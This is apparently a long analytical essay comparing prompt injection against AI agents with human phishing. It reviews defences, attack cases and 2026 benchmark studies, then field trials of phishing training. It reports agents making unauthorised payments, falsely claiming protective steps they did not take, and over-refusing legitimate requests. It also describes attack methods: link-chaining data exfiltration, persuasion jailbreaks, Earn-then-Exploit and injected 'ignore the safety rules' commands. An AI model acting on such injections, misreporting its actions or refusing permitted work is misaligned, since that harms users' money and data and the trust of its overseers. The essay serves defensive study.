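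But Hardy's repair did not depend on the compiler's judgement either, and developers can make a similar change in the software around a model, as in CaMeL. The NCSC post itself recommends a simpler rule, from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to the level of whichever party's information it is processing. An assistant reading a stranger's e-mail could then do only what the stranger is allowed to do, however badly the e-mail misled it. So a system can enforce a boundary even if the model inside it has none. David C's advice depends on this, since there would otherwise be little point in designing safeguards around the model.

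A case from 2026 shows what such a rule can prevent. Willison relayed reports that hackers had gained access to well-known people's Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support bot to link a new e-mail address to them. He thought this hardly qualified as prompt injection. It does fit Hardy's pattern, because the hackers had no right to change the address and the bot used its own right to change it for them. If the bot had held only the rights of the person it was talking to, it could not have made the change, however gullible it was.

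The rule suits the invoice assistant less well. A supplier has no right to spend the firm's money, so an assistant with only the supplier's rights could read the invoice but not pay it. Somebody or something with the firm's authority must then decide whether to pay, based partly on what the supplier says. This problem didn't arise with Hardy's compiler, because the only question there was whether the customer was entitled to use a file, and the capability was enough to answer it.

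### Sources, sinks and Safe Url

OpenAI uses source-sink analysis, a method from conventional security engineering, to decide where an agent needs limits. A source is any way for an attacker to influence the system, such as an incoming e-mail. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending a message or making a payment. An attacker needs both, so a designer can look for routes from a source to a sink and put a safeguard on each route.

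Most of the attacks OpenAI sees against ChatGPT try to make it send private information from a conversation to an outsider. In most cases the company knows of, the model refuses because of its training. For the rest, OpenAI built a check called Safe Url.

An agent can leak a user's information through the web addresses it requests. If an address includes the user's home town, the site's owner can read the town in the server's log. The user may see nothing, because the agent might only have loaded an image in the background. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a list of trusted sites would not be enough, because a trusted site can redirect a visitor elsewhere, and a strict list would produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them.

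Safe Url instead looks up the exact address in an index of public web pages, compiled by a crawler with no access to users' conversations. If the address is in the index, it existed independently of the conversation, so it is unlikely to contain the user's secrets and the agent may load it. If not, the system either tells the agent to try another way or warns the user and asks them to decide.

This check works even when the attack has completely taken over the model, because it depends on the address and not on how the model interprets the page. OpenAI says that Safe Url prevents an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the address itself, but does not ensure that a page is truthful or free of harmful instructions. In the invoice example, it would not stop a payment to the fraudster, so payments need a separate limit.

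Limits outside the model can also have flaws. Anthropic's Claude had a comparable rule that let its page-fetching tool open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned. Willison describes how Ayush Paul found an exception for links on pages the tool had already fetched. Paul built a site on which the agent spelled out private details by choosing one link after another, and obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic fixed this by removing the exception. It didn't have to make the model less gullible, because this was an ordinary flaw in the surrounding software. Even someone who thinks the model's weakness is permanent therefore needs vendors to find and patch flaws in the limits.

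OpenAI also offers a stricter setting, Lockdown Mode, which restricts outgoing network requests but makes ChatGPT somewhat less useful. It does not stop hostile text from reaching the model or distorting an answer. Willison approved of the mode but inferred from it that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined data thief.

The human analogy affects how tight such limits should be. OpenAI advises starting from the controls a person would have. David C tells designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools. Suppose the firm lets a clerk make any payment under $5,000 without approval. That limit may be adequate for a clerk, who would probably become suspicious at the tenth payment to the same new account in an afternoon. An attacker in control of the payment tool would keep going, so the assistant also needs a cap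 on the total. Designers can see this from David C's test without any theory of how models resemble people, which makes the test the safer starting point.

Caps also suit some harms better than others. A firm can decide to risk $50 per refund, but it cannot usefully cap the harm from leaking a confidential file or sending a resignation letter. The designer has to block such actions or require approval for them.

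### Bugs in ordinary software

Ordinary software also has weaknesses that are "never fully solved". Hardly anyone expects to find the last bug in a web browser, for example. OpenAI has compared prompt injection to scams, but also to the computer viruses of the early 2000s. Viruses are a software problem that people manage but never eliminate. So a weakness isn't human just because it is permanent, and engineers can still work on it.

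In Lenny's Podcast's *Sander Schulhoff 2.0* (2025), the AI security researcher Sander Schulhoff says, "You can patch a bug, but you can't patch a brain." He has a point, but only about what a single repair achieves. A parameterised query stops a whole class of attack. When a company trains a model against a newly discovered injection, that attack may fail and similar ones may become rarer, but nobody can list the attacks that still work. David C makes the same point about filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword a message in endless ways.

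OpenAI's own language mixes the ideas of fixable software and lasting susceptibility. In a December 2025 post, the company described discovering and patching exploits, and a "discovery-to-fix loop" in which an automated attacker finds a new class of attack and the company trains the agent to resist it. It also said that the nature of prompt injection makes deterministic guarantees challenging. After a security update, the agent caught an e-mail that had once made it resign on the user's behalf, and asked the user how to proceed. The update closed a known route of attack, but OpenAI did not claim to have removed the vulnerability.

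Conventional code can have the same problem. Willison describes an agent from the data company Snowflake that ran certain commands without approval because they matched a list of safe ones. An attacker could put a harmful command inside a permitted one. Snowflake fixed the flaw, but Willison considers such lists inherently unreliable and would rather restrict everything the agent's process can do. Some repairs to ordinary software remove a whole class of attack, while others remove only one example. Nobody has yet found a repair to the model itself that removes a whole class.

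### The charge of shifting responsibility

*OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, an article on the AI news site The Decoder, objects to comparing prompt injection with scams. Phishing exploits human weaknesses such as inattention, trust and time pressure, and organisations can train people to resist it. Prompt injection exploits a technical weakness in language models. The article argues that finding a fix is therefore OpenAI's job, and that the comparison shifts responsibility onto users, or at least implies that it is acceptable for agents to fall for scams because people do.

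Some of OpenAI's advice supports this view. OpenAI asks users to limit the accounts an agent can access, give it specific instructions and review its requests for confirmation carefully. On sensitive sites such as a bank's, it wants them to watch the agent work. This asks a lot of someone who bought an agent to save time, and people are poor at it. Willison describes a test in which 1,053 paid participants used Anthropic's coding agent and, partway through, were asked to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused. Anthropic published the figure in support of its own automatic reviewer, which it said would have blocked 89% of the commands. Anthropic therefore had an interest in the result, but the figure still suggests that asking users for confirmation is a weak last defence.

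The best reply to The Decoder is that responsible organisations do not put the burden on users even when the users themselves are the ones being fooled. NCSC's guidance *Phishing attacks* says that no training can teach people to spot every phishing e-mail and that blaming them for clicking doesn't work. Some attacks will always get through, so the organisation should limit the damage, for example by giving privileged access only to people who need it and by verifying important requests through a second channel. A technical director whom Infosecurity Magazine calls "Dave C", and who apparently wrote the 2025 post on prompt injection, had earlier argued that organisations are responsible for protecting their people from phishing. If agents are like employees in this respect, whoever controls their access has more work to do.

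With agents, the vendor and the firm that installs the agent share that control. The vendor decides how the model is trained and which checks surround it, while the firm decides which accounts and payment powers to give it. Someone using a browser agent at home can log out of a few sites but has no security department, so the vendor has to do most of the work of limiting harm. The Decoder is therefore right to hold OpenAI responsible, though the company can meet part of that responsibility without fixing the model, by building better limits or withholding dangerous capabilities. The Decoder doubts that agents should handle banking or confidential documents while the flaw remains. David C, who thinks the flaw probably will remain, gives similar advice for any system that cannot tolerate the risk.

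## How far AI gullibility resembles human gullibility

OpenAI's advice to give an agent the same controls as a person makes sense if agents fail in the same situations as people. If agents also fail in other situations, a firm that copies its accounts department's safeguards will leave gaps. In 2026, several research teams investigated this by trying sales and fraud techniques on language models.

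### Persuasion techniques

*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), published in the journal *PNAS* in May, reports the largest of these tests. The researchers tested seven principles of persuasion from a book by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a member of the team: authority, commitment, liking, reciprocity, scarcity, social proof (what others do) and unity (a sense of shared identity). They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash how to make six regulated substances. For each principle, they wrote one prompt that used it and a control of similar length and tone that did not. They ran every combination 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations.

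Persuasion raised the models' average compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and persuasion principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. Commitment, in which the model first answers an easier question of the same kind, had the largest effect (47% to 83%), followed by unity (23% to 45%). In an example from Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards*, Haiku complied 6% of the time when the question came from an unknown woman and 66% when it came from "your sister".

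These were jailbreaks, with the user as the attacker, so they are only indirect evidence about strangers deceiving agents. The control prompts also complicate the comparison with people, because compliance without any persuasion ranged from 19% to 57% across sets of controls, although the models and substances were the same. One set, written like a message from one program to another, got 54%. Incidental wording therefore changed compliance about as much as the strongest persuasion technique did.

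Resistance to persuasion does seem to be improving. In the team's earlier study of GPT-4o mini, persuasion raised compliance from 33.4% to 72.1%, though part of that study used an easier request, to insult the user. The newer models' reasoning sometimes included remarks that the user was flattering them. But Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton that it would be surprising if the problem ever went away completely.

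The resemblance is less clear for the door-in-the-face technique, which the *PNAS* study left out. People who have just refused a large request are more likely to grant a smaller one. In the original 1975 field experiment, the technique raised compliance from 16.7% to 50.0%. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested it on nine models with 60 questions, each asking for one unfavourable opinion about a type of institution. The user first demanded that the model give a complete ranking, declare it objectively correct and abuse anyone who disagreed. After the model refused, the user asked for just one pick.

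Claude Opus 5 answered 65.8% of the time after refusing the larger request, compared with 29.3% when asked directly, a larger gain than in the human experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered less often after refusing, 1.7% of the time compared with 24.7%. Of the three models in the *PNAS* study, Haiku 4.5 became less willing and the other two barely changed. A model that complies more under one human persuasion technique may therefore show no change under another, or even comply less. Jordan used only one type of question and does not generalise beyond it, but that is enough to show that the human pattern does not hold for models in general.

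### Fraud by conversation

*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests a problem closer to the finance manager's. Its benchmark gives an agent a user's simulated accounts, contacts and passwords in more than 30 applications. Another model, GPT-5.4, plays a fraudster who exchanges messages with the agent over many turns but cannot alter its instructions or tool results. The 320 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, draw on documented fraud cases and advice from anti-fraud specialists. In one, the fraudster poses as the user's mother and says the father is in hospital. The fraudster first asks for $50 for parking and food, then works up to larger sums and a password.

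An attack succeeds if the agent makes an unauthorised payment or gives away sensitive information. On the Chinese tasks, the success rate averaged about 54% across eleven models, ranging from 16.9% against GPT-6 to 84.3% against Qwen3-8B, a small open model. On the English tasks, which the researchers ran without GPT-6, it ranged from 38.8% to 94.4%.

Some of the failures closely resemble human ones. Agents that had made one small payment went on to make larger ones, judging each request separately. Scams that people had designed from real cases with human victims succeeded 84.3% of the time against Qwen3-8B, compared with 31.3% for the best set invented by a language model. The invented scams tended to ask for implausible sums straight away and lacked emotional pull, which would presumably put off a human victim too.

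The agents seldom checked what the fraudster told them. In half of the tasks they could have called the supposed relative or looked up a record, but on average the models verified only 14.5% of the claims that needed checking. Attacks succeeded much more often when checking was impossible, but checking was not enough by itself. DeepSeek-v4 verified the largest share of claims (31.6%) and still failed in 75% of the Chinese tasks, while GPT-6 verified only 13.8% and seems to have resisted the attacks through general caution.

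GPT-5.4 had the second-lowest failure rate, 18.1%, but in a separate test it refused 45% of legitimate requests. An agent can avoid being defrauded by refusing too many requests, as a clerk could by turning away genuine payments. Agents also sometimes reported protective steps they had not taken, such as calling the police. He et al. counted 195 unfounded claims of action by Claude Opus 4.6 on the Chinese tasks, so a firm investigating an incident should rely on the tool records rather than the agent's account.

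### Deception with a command added

The researchers then repeated the tasks with injected commands in the fraudster's messages, such as an order to ignore the safety rules and pay at once. These are the attack success rates for some of the models:

| Model | Chinese, deception only | Chinese, with commands | English, deception only | English, with commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 42.5% | not tested | not tested |
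| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% | 43.1% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.4 with safety instructions | 0.6% | 45.0% | 16.3% | 70.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 15.6% | 40.6% | 23.8% |
| GLM-5 | 61.8% | 56.2% | 53.7% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 86.2% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

Adding commands to the message made GPT-6 two and a half times as likely to fail but cut Opus 4.6's failures by more than half. He and colleagues explain that Opus recognised the commands as an attack and became more defensive, which made the subtler part of the message less effective too. Most clerks would probably react like Opus and grow more suspicious if a caller who claimed to be the chief executive suddenly told them to ignore the firm's rules. GPT-6's reaction has no obvious human parallel.

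Resisting deception and resisting commands therefore appear to be separate abilities. The clearest example is GPT-5.4 with safety instructions, which was almost immune to the Chinese scams until the fraudster added a command. He and colleagues go too far in calling the two abilities orthogonal, because the four models that failed most often against deception alone also failed most often against the combined attack. Some overlap is expected, though, since the combined attack contains the same deception. For a firm choosing an assistant, a good score against hidden commands (case A) is weak evidence of resistance to false invoices (case B), and vice versa.

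The team also used the benchmark's environment to train Qwen3-8B. GPT-5.4 generated new scams and revised its methods based on what had worked. Qwen received a reward for each useful check, a penalty for each dangerous action, and a score for the outcome. Training cut the success rate of the Chinese scams from 84.3% to 38.8%, and of the versions with commands from 86.2% to 51.3%. Verification rose from 9.9% to 24.7%. The trained model refused only 5% of legitimate requests, so indiscriminate refusal does not explain the improvement. Its scores on general tests hardly changed.

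This suggests that case B may be repairable inside the model. But GPT-5.4 played the fraudster in both training and testing, so Qwen may partly have learned that one model's tactics. The 38.8% failure rate is also still far too high for an assistant that handles payments.

### Help first, harm later

Successful scams on people are often slow, as the Schneier on Security essay on prompt injection points out. In "pig-butchering" frauds, for example, a scammer builds trust online over a long period before taking the victim's money. In *The Long Con on the Web*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tried a shorter version on coding agents doing office work. In their attack, Earn-then-Exploit, a website first gives the agent five pieces of correct help with its task that it can check. The site then presents an action outside the task, such as sending a confirmation letter to an outsider in the firm's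 name, as the next required step.

They built 56 simulated business settings, and in each one the agent could finish its work without taking the harmful step. The attack succeeded in 71.4% of them on average, from 60.7% for an agent running Qwen3.7-Plus to 85.7% for OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5. These figures count an attack as successful if either of two attempts worked, so the rate for a single attempt would be lower. Average success rates for more conventional injections were between 19.6% and 32.1%.

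The earlier help made the attack more likely to succeed. Against Codex, it succeeded in 25.0% of settings with no help beforehand and 85.7% after five pieces of it. For an agent running GLM-5.3-Flash, success rose from 37.5% to 67.9%. This looks like misplaced trust, although other cues mattered just as much to Codex. When the researchers kept the help but removed any one of five other elements, such as a cited policy, a deadline or official branding, success fell to 29% or less. The explanation may be that a run of correct steps from one site makes the next step look like part of the job. Xu and colleagues claim only "trust-like behavior" and say they cannot prove that agents develop trust as people do.

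Their defence does not try to make the agent less trusting. Before any action on a list of sensitive ones, the agent has to make three checks:

- that the action comes from the user or a system rule, or that the user has explicitly approved it;
- that there is no safe way to complete the task without it;
- that the firm's permission table allows it.

With this authorisation check, the attack success rate fell to 0% for both agents tested, and they completed every task. Accounts departments use the same safeguard when they require a purchase order even from a long-standing supplier, and it suits agents well too. However, Xu and colleagues wrote the check as instructions in the system prompt, so it depends on the model following them. They also did not report an attack designed to get around it. A firm would be safer if ordinary software enforced at least the permission table.

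### Coercion and plausibility

A comparison of weak and strong models suggests the attacks that still work are becoming more like fraud. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) had GPT-5 write and refine injections for 80 pairs of user task and attacker goal in AgentDojo. About 45% of attempts succeeded against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, but under 5% against GPT-5 itself.

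The researchers divide these injections into coercive and exploitative ones. A coercive injection is meant to override the user's task, for instance by posing as an urgent system alert. This often worked on Qwen at the first attempt but largely failed on GPT-5. An exploitative injection makes the harmful action look like part of the user's task. In one example, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the injection supplies the attacker's bank details as ordinary payment instructions. GPT-5 flagged the account number as irregular and requested confirmation, but still used it in its payment plan. In another example, the injection presents the harmful action as a technical step that must come before the user's request.

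The hidden command in case A can take either form. The false invoice in case B is purely exploitative, since it contains only what an invoice normally contains. Hofer and colleagues base the distinction on reading successful attacks rather than counting each type, but it fits OpenAI's experience that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. If this trend continues, the human analogy will describe successful attacks better. However, GPT-6's results on *SEA* give reason not to assume that commands have stopped working.

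### Similar behaviour and its causes

Meincke and colleagues suggest that models might respond to persuasion as people do because their training text is full of people deferring to experts and returning favours, and because human raters then reward answers that seem polite and cooperative. On this account, a model learns the outward pattern of human compliance without the experience behind it. *AttackEval* (2026), a study of prompt injection, similarly says that threats can trigger learned compliance even though the model is not genuinely threatened.

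Other evidence points to causes that have little to do with human psychology. Ye and colleagues attached forged reasoning to harmful requests, written in the style each model uses for its own reasoning. Absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked about as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%). Rewriting the forgeries in a different style, with the same arguments, cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. Success depended far more on whether the text sounded like the model's own reasoning than on what it argued.

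They also trained classifiers to estimate, from a model's internal activity, which source the model attributed a passage to. The classifiers were trained only on identical text with different role tags, yet they identified reasoning-style text as the model's own reasoning even when it was tagged as user text. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. People also mistake one source for another, as when a clerk accepts a forged e-mail from the chief executive, but a clerk who reads a stranger's letter does not mistake its contents for their own thoughts.

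Models can also fail on messages that would persuade no human. Hofer and colleagues' second method searches for effective sequences of tokens, and some of the sequences that worked on Qwen3-4B were a plain command surrounded by gibberish.

An AI system can respond to manipulation much as a person would, but for different reasons. In *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, Boots (2026) had Qwen3-4B agree to help another agent with a draft. The other agent then asked for the draft to be published, which the user had not approved. Reminding the model of its earlier agreement raised its rate of unauthorised requests from 43.3% to 96.7%. This may not reflect a humanlike desire to be consistent, because the model also made an unauthorised request in all 60 episodes with no earlier agreement, where such a desire should have had the least effect. Those episodes differed in other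 ways too, so they do not establish the cause, but Boots is right to warn against inferring a human process from the behaviour.

In case B, psychology may not be the main issue, because the clerk and the assistant both lack the same facts and the same checks protect both. In case A, the best available explanation is confusion about where a text came from. Staff training doesn't address a command that a person would never have seen.

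Similar behaviour is weak evidence of a similar cause, and how much this matters depends on the safeguard. A payment cap works whatever the reason for the mistake, but a warning works only if it changes how the reader behaves. The safety instructions that protected GPT-5.4 from plain deception, for example, gave much weaker protection once the fraudster added a command. A firm can apply its accounts department's caps and independent checks to an AI agent with some confidence, but it should test warnings and training on the agent itself.

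### Differences between staff and copies of a model

An organisation that runs many copies of one model would differ from an organisation with many employees, even if models responded to every message as people do.

Copies of a model in the same product have the same weaknesses, although chance and the surrounding text still vary the result. Human clerks differ in experience and mood, so a message that fools one may not fool the next. The models' shared weaknesses favour the software view, since one report can reveal a problem that affects every customer. They also undermine the common safeguard of having a second clerk review payments, because a second copy of the model may miss what the first one missed. A different model makes a better reviewer, and Hofer and colleagues found that their gibberish attacks mostly failed against other companies' models.

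**Attackers can rehearse.** A fraudster who practises on a particular clerk may arouse suspicion, but anyone with access to the same model can try thousands of messages on it before sending one to the firm. Attackers have long prepared in this way for ordinary software. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) points out that this preparation is imperfect, because real attackers rarely know exactly how a firm has set up its agent, and each failed attempt on the real target risks detection. Still, a low failure rate against typical scams is less reassuring if the scam that arrives has already worked in testing. The threat resembles a software threat, but the most dependable response is the one that proponents of the susceptibility view recommend, a limit that holds even when the attack works. Vendors can also rehearse attacks, as OpenAI does with its automated attacker.

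**Agents do not fear dismissal.** Employees have jobs and reputations to protect, which gives them a reason to be careful but can also make them obey a fake chief executive or hide a mistake. A model has no job to lose, so the firm can't use the threat of dismissal as a deterrent, yet threatening language can still affect the model's output. This supports the software view, because only the vendor and the firm can respond to penalties. The missing deterrent matters less than it might seem, though, because the NCSC says that blaming employees for clicking doesn't work well either.

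**Staff can warn one another.** A clerk who spots a false invoice can alert the whole office within minutes. By default, an AI agent that recognises an attack in one conversation doesn't alert copies of itself working in others. The firm can add such alerts itself, for example with software that collects suspicious messages and blocks similar ones everywhere. Until it does, or the vendor issues an update, the same message may work on one copy after another. In the meantime, the firm has to rely on limits on payments and access, which favours the susceptibility view.

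The strongest point for the software view is that a vendor can change every copy of a model at once, which no employer can do with its staff. If training like that in *SEA* works on a commercial model, every customer benefits. An update can also make things worse for everyone at once. In a further test by Xu and colleagues, the Earn-then-Exploit attack succeeded in 25.0% of settings against GLM-5.1 and 67.9% against the newer GLM-5.3-Flash. They attribute this to the newer model carrying out steps more readily without further checks, though the two models may differ in other ways besides age. A firm should therefore test a new version before letting it make payments.

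## What phishing training achieves with people

The remedies in the susceptibility view come from organisations' long experience of phishing, and the most familiar is staff training. Regulators and insurers often expect it, and the US health department recommends that medium and large healthcare organisations send their staff simulated phishing e-mails every month. Phishing would be a poor example of a permanent weakness if training made employees reliably hard to fool. If training does little, organisations must be relying on other protection, and a firm with an invoice assistant would want to know what it is.

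Training usually takes two forms. Annual awareness training is an online course, often with a quiz. In embedded training, the organisation sends its staff harmless imitations of phishing e-mails, and anyone who clicks the link lands on a page that explains the mistake. The theory is that people learn best just after an error.

### The UC San Diego Health trial

The most informative test of embedded training is *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025). It analysed eight months of simulated phishing sent during 2023 to 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre in California.

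The medical centre randomly divided its staff into five groups of about 3,950. In the control group, anyone who clicked on a simulated phishing link saw an ordinary "page not found" error. The other four groups saw training pages. These either showed static tips or took the employee through questions about warning signs, and they either gave general advice or discussed the actual e-mail that the employee had fallen for.

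Each employee received one simulated e-mail a month, from a set of ten. The order varied within every group so that an unusually tempting message would not reach everyone in the same month. Clicking the link counted as a failure.

On average, the failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower in the trained groups than in the control group. After allowing for which e-mail people received, the month and their earlier failures, Ho and colleagues put the odds of failing 9.5% lower with training (95% confidence interval 5% to 14%). The benefit is therefore probably real, but it is tiny compared with the differences between e-mails. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about resetting their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. These are the failure rates for six of the ten e-mails:

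| Subject of the e-mail | No training | Range across the four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Benefits enrolment | 9.0% | 6.7–7.0% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

A better story helps a fraudster far more than training helps the medical centre. Passing a few tests also doesn't show that someone is safe. In the first month 9.7% of staff clicked, and by the end of the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once. Hundreds of people passed seven tests and then failed the last one.

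The 1.7-point figure describes the training programme as a whole, not the effect of a lesson on someone who takes it. Only people who clicked saw the training page, and about one in ten did in a typical campaign. Many members of the trained groups had therefore seen no training when a given e-mail arrived.

Staff who did see the training page usually closed it quickly, with over half of sessions ending within 10 seconds. Depending on the version, between 37% and 51% of sessions had no measurable duration, although script-blocking software may account for some of these. Staff formally completed 24% of sessions. Other work is a more likely reason for this than fatigue with the training, because they completed about the same share of first sessions (23%) as of later ones (24%).

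Ho and colleagues found that, among employees assigned the question-and-answer versions of the training, the minority who completed a session had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than those who did not. This may be a selection effect. People who answer every question on a page they could close are probably more careful to begin with, and they might have done better later without the lesson.

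The researchers offer one reason to think the lesson itself helped. If the only explanation were that careful people are more likely to finish their training, those who completed the static pages should also have done better, and they did not. But finishing a static page only took a click on a button at the bottom, whereas the interactive versions required an answer to every question. Staff completed 33% of sessions with the general static page and only 16% with the general interactive one, so those who finished the interactive page may have been a more diligent group. Only a trial that got a random half of the staff to finish the exercise could settle this.

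With the static pages, however, each additional session an employee completed was associated with about 18.5% higher odds of failing later. Selection could explain this too, because only employees who keep failing get the chance to complete several sessions.

The trial also provided some evidence about annual training. Every employee had to take a course each year, on dates spread across the calendar, so some had finished it a few weeks before a simulated e-mail and others nearly a year before. Earlier research suggests that what people learn on such courses fades within months. If the course helped, people who had taken it recently should have clicked less. Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between the time since training and the chance of failing a simulation. Staff whose training was more than a year out of date did about as well as those who had finished within the past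 month.

This part of the study is weaker because everyone had to take the course, so the comparison would not reveal a benefit that lasted undiminished for more than a year. Still, an organisation that repeats a course every year presumably expects the effect to wear off.

### Three other field trials

An earlier trial had a more discouraging result. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun (2022) followed more than 14,000 employees of a large company with businesses in logistics, finance, transport and IT. Each received eight simulated phishing e-mails over 15 months. Half saw a training page if they did something dangerous, such as entering a password on a fake website or enabling macros (small programs) in an attachment. The other half saw no such page.

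The half with training did worse, with 2,730 dangerous actions compared with 2,155 in the other half, and 801 people who clicked on two or more e-mails compared with 647. Some people may have mistaken the training page for a security system that had caught a real attack. In a survey afterwards, 43% of the respondents who remembered the page agreed that seeing it made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad e-mails. But only 151 of the 1,000 people invited completed the survey, so this explanation is little more than a plausible guess.

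Some of the same researchers ran a shorter trial to find out which part of embedded training makes it effective (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024, *Content, Nudges and Incentives*). They sent 4,554 employees of a company in Switzerland three simulated phishing e-mails over six weeks, each leading to a fake login page. Some participants who entered their details saw a training page. Others got an e-mail the next morning, copied to their manager, which warned that another failure would mean compulsory training but did not teach them how to spot phishing. The control group received no feedback.

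This time training beat no training. Among people who failed at least one test, 7.9% of the control group went on to enter their details on all three fake sites, compared with 0.7% of those who saw only the training page and 1.5% of those who got only the warning e-mail. Those percentages represent only about ten, one and two people. The difference between the training page and the warning e-mail was not statistically significant on this measure of dangerous actions, but the warning e-mail did better on clicks.

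Lain, Jost and colleagues conclude that embedded training works as a reminder and that its content adds no detectable benefit. Interviews with 25 employees support this. Most of those who remembered the training page had not read it, and the few who had read it already knew the advice. They had failed because they were hurrying through a full inbox. The warning e-mail also carried a threat, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the reminder and how much from a manager's attention. If the reminder wears off, that would help explain why the 2022 trial, whose e-mails were much further apart, found no benefit. Giving a box of chocolates to employees who reported a test e-mail made no measurable difference.

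One objection to these trials is that most of the staff barely engaged with the training. Rozema and Davis avoided this problem in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* by training people before testing them. At an American financial technology firm, 6,023 employees watched lectures and took a quiz, and 6,026 did the same and then worked through interactive exercises. A control group of 462 got no training until the study was over. Everyone received one simulated phishing e-mail within three months.

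Of the trained employees, 10.5% clicked, compared with 9.8% of the control group. Reporting rates were 9.7% and 8.9%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the exercises did not help significantly either. The difficulty of the e-mail, which three security staff graded on a NIST scale, again mattered far more. Click rates rose from 7.0% for easy e-mails to 15.0% for hard ones.

The study's title is somewhat stronger than its evidence. The control group had only 462 people, so chance could easily hide a benefit as small as the one at UC San Diego Health. Rozema and Davis also found signs that training reduced clicks on the hardest e-mails by more than nine percentage points. That would be valuable if it held up, but it rests on only the part of the control group that received a hard e-mail. At the medical centre, training made the largest proportional difference to one of the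 easiest e-mails, so the two studies don't consistently show where training helps.

An older experiment had a similar result. In *Going Spear Phishing*, Caputo, Pfleeger and colleagues (2014) sent employees three rounds of simulated phishing emails and gave training to some of those who clicked. According to Ho and colleagues, the trained and control groups did not differ significantly. Many participants never read the training, and many clicked either every link or none, which suggests that lasting differences between people affected their clicking more than anything they learned during the experiment.

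Together, these trials make a large benefit from ordinary training unlikely. Their results differ on whether it helps slightly, does slight harm or has no effect, and the answer may depend on the training page and how often people are reminded. Even Proofpoint, which supplied the embedded training at UC San Diego Health, accepts that recent large trials with control groups have found almost no benefit from annual training and phishing programmes.

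### The favourable evidence

Many studies have found that training works. *Lessons From a Real World Evaluation of Anti-Phishing Training* (Kumaraguru and Sheng, 2008) tested an early form of embedded training on employees of a Portuguese company and reported that its success in the laboratory carried over to the workplace. *Measuring the effectiveness of embedded phishing exercises* (Siadati, Palka and colleagues, 2017) analysed 115,080 test e-mails sent to 19,180 people in one organisation. According to Ho and colleagues, Siadati's team concluded that training did seem to help people recognise persuasive phishing, but they had no randomised control group, so they estimated its effect with a statistical model.

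The broadest summary, *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024), combined 69 studies of cybersecurity training, not all of it about phishing. The average effect was 0.75 standard deviations, which is fairly large. The effect was 1.02 on attitudes, knowledge and other things that are supposed to predict behaviour, but only 0.36 on behaviour itself, with a confidence interval that includes zero (−0.09 to 0.80).

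That interval includes both no effect and a large one, so it doesn't prove that training fails to change what people do. It does show that the impressive overall figure comes largely from tests of what people know or intend. According to the researchers' own summary, Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs*, 48 of the studies used such measures and 33 measured behaviour, some by asking participants what they had done. The employees Lain, Jost and colleagues interviewed had entered their passwords even though they would have scored well on a knowledge test.

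The best recent evidence for training comes from *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025), a year-long study of more than 1,300 employees at 20 companies under one European owner. It examined compulsory training, which the 2022 trial did not test. Anyone who fell for a simulated phishing e-mail had to complete a short course before going back to work. The failure rate was 8.5% in January, before this training began, and averaged 4.2% in the last three months of the year.

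If the courses caused that fall, they achieved far more than the programme at UC San Diego Health. But Tóth and colleagues describe no untrained group, and their 31 e-mails varied widely, with failure rates from zero to 36%. They also report that about 70% of the people who failed once never failed again, which they credit to the immediate feedback. But in the 2022 trial by Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun, 69% of the people who clicked once never clicked again, even though half of the participants had no training page and the page seemed to do harm. Most people who make an occasional mistake don't repeat it soon, with or without training.

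### The need for a control group

If UC San Diego Health had trained everyone and sent the vacation-policy e-mail in January and the Outlook e-mail in August, its failure rate would have fallen from about 31% to about 2%, and the security team could have credited the training. If the e-mails had gone out in the opposite order, the same training would have appeared to make things much worse. An untrained control group that receives the same e-mails at the same time helps prevent this mistake, because its failure rate also changes with the e-mail.

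A simple before-and-after comparison can make training look more effective than it is, even when nobody intends to mislead. Careless staff may be more likely to leave during the year. New employees also affect the comparison. In some months of the European study, they made up less than 10% of the workforce but about a quarter of the failures. In August, many employees in that study were on holiday and clicked on nothing. Someone under pressure to reach a target can also choose e-mails that are easier to recognise as phishing. Rozema and Davis point out that an organisation aiming for a click rate of about 2% may reach it this way without being any safer.

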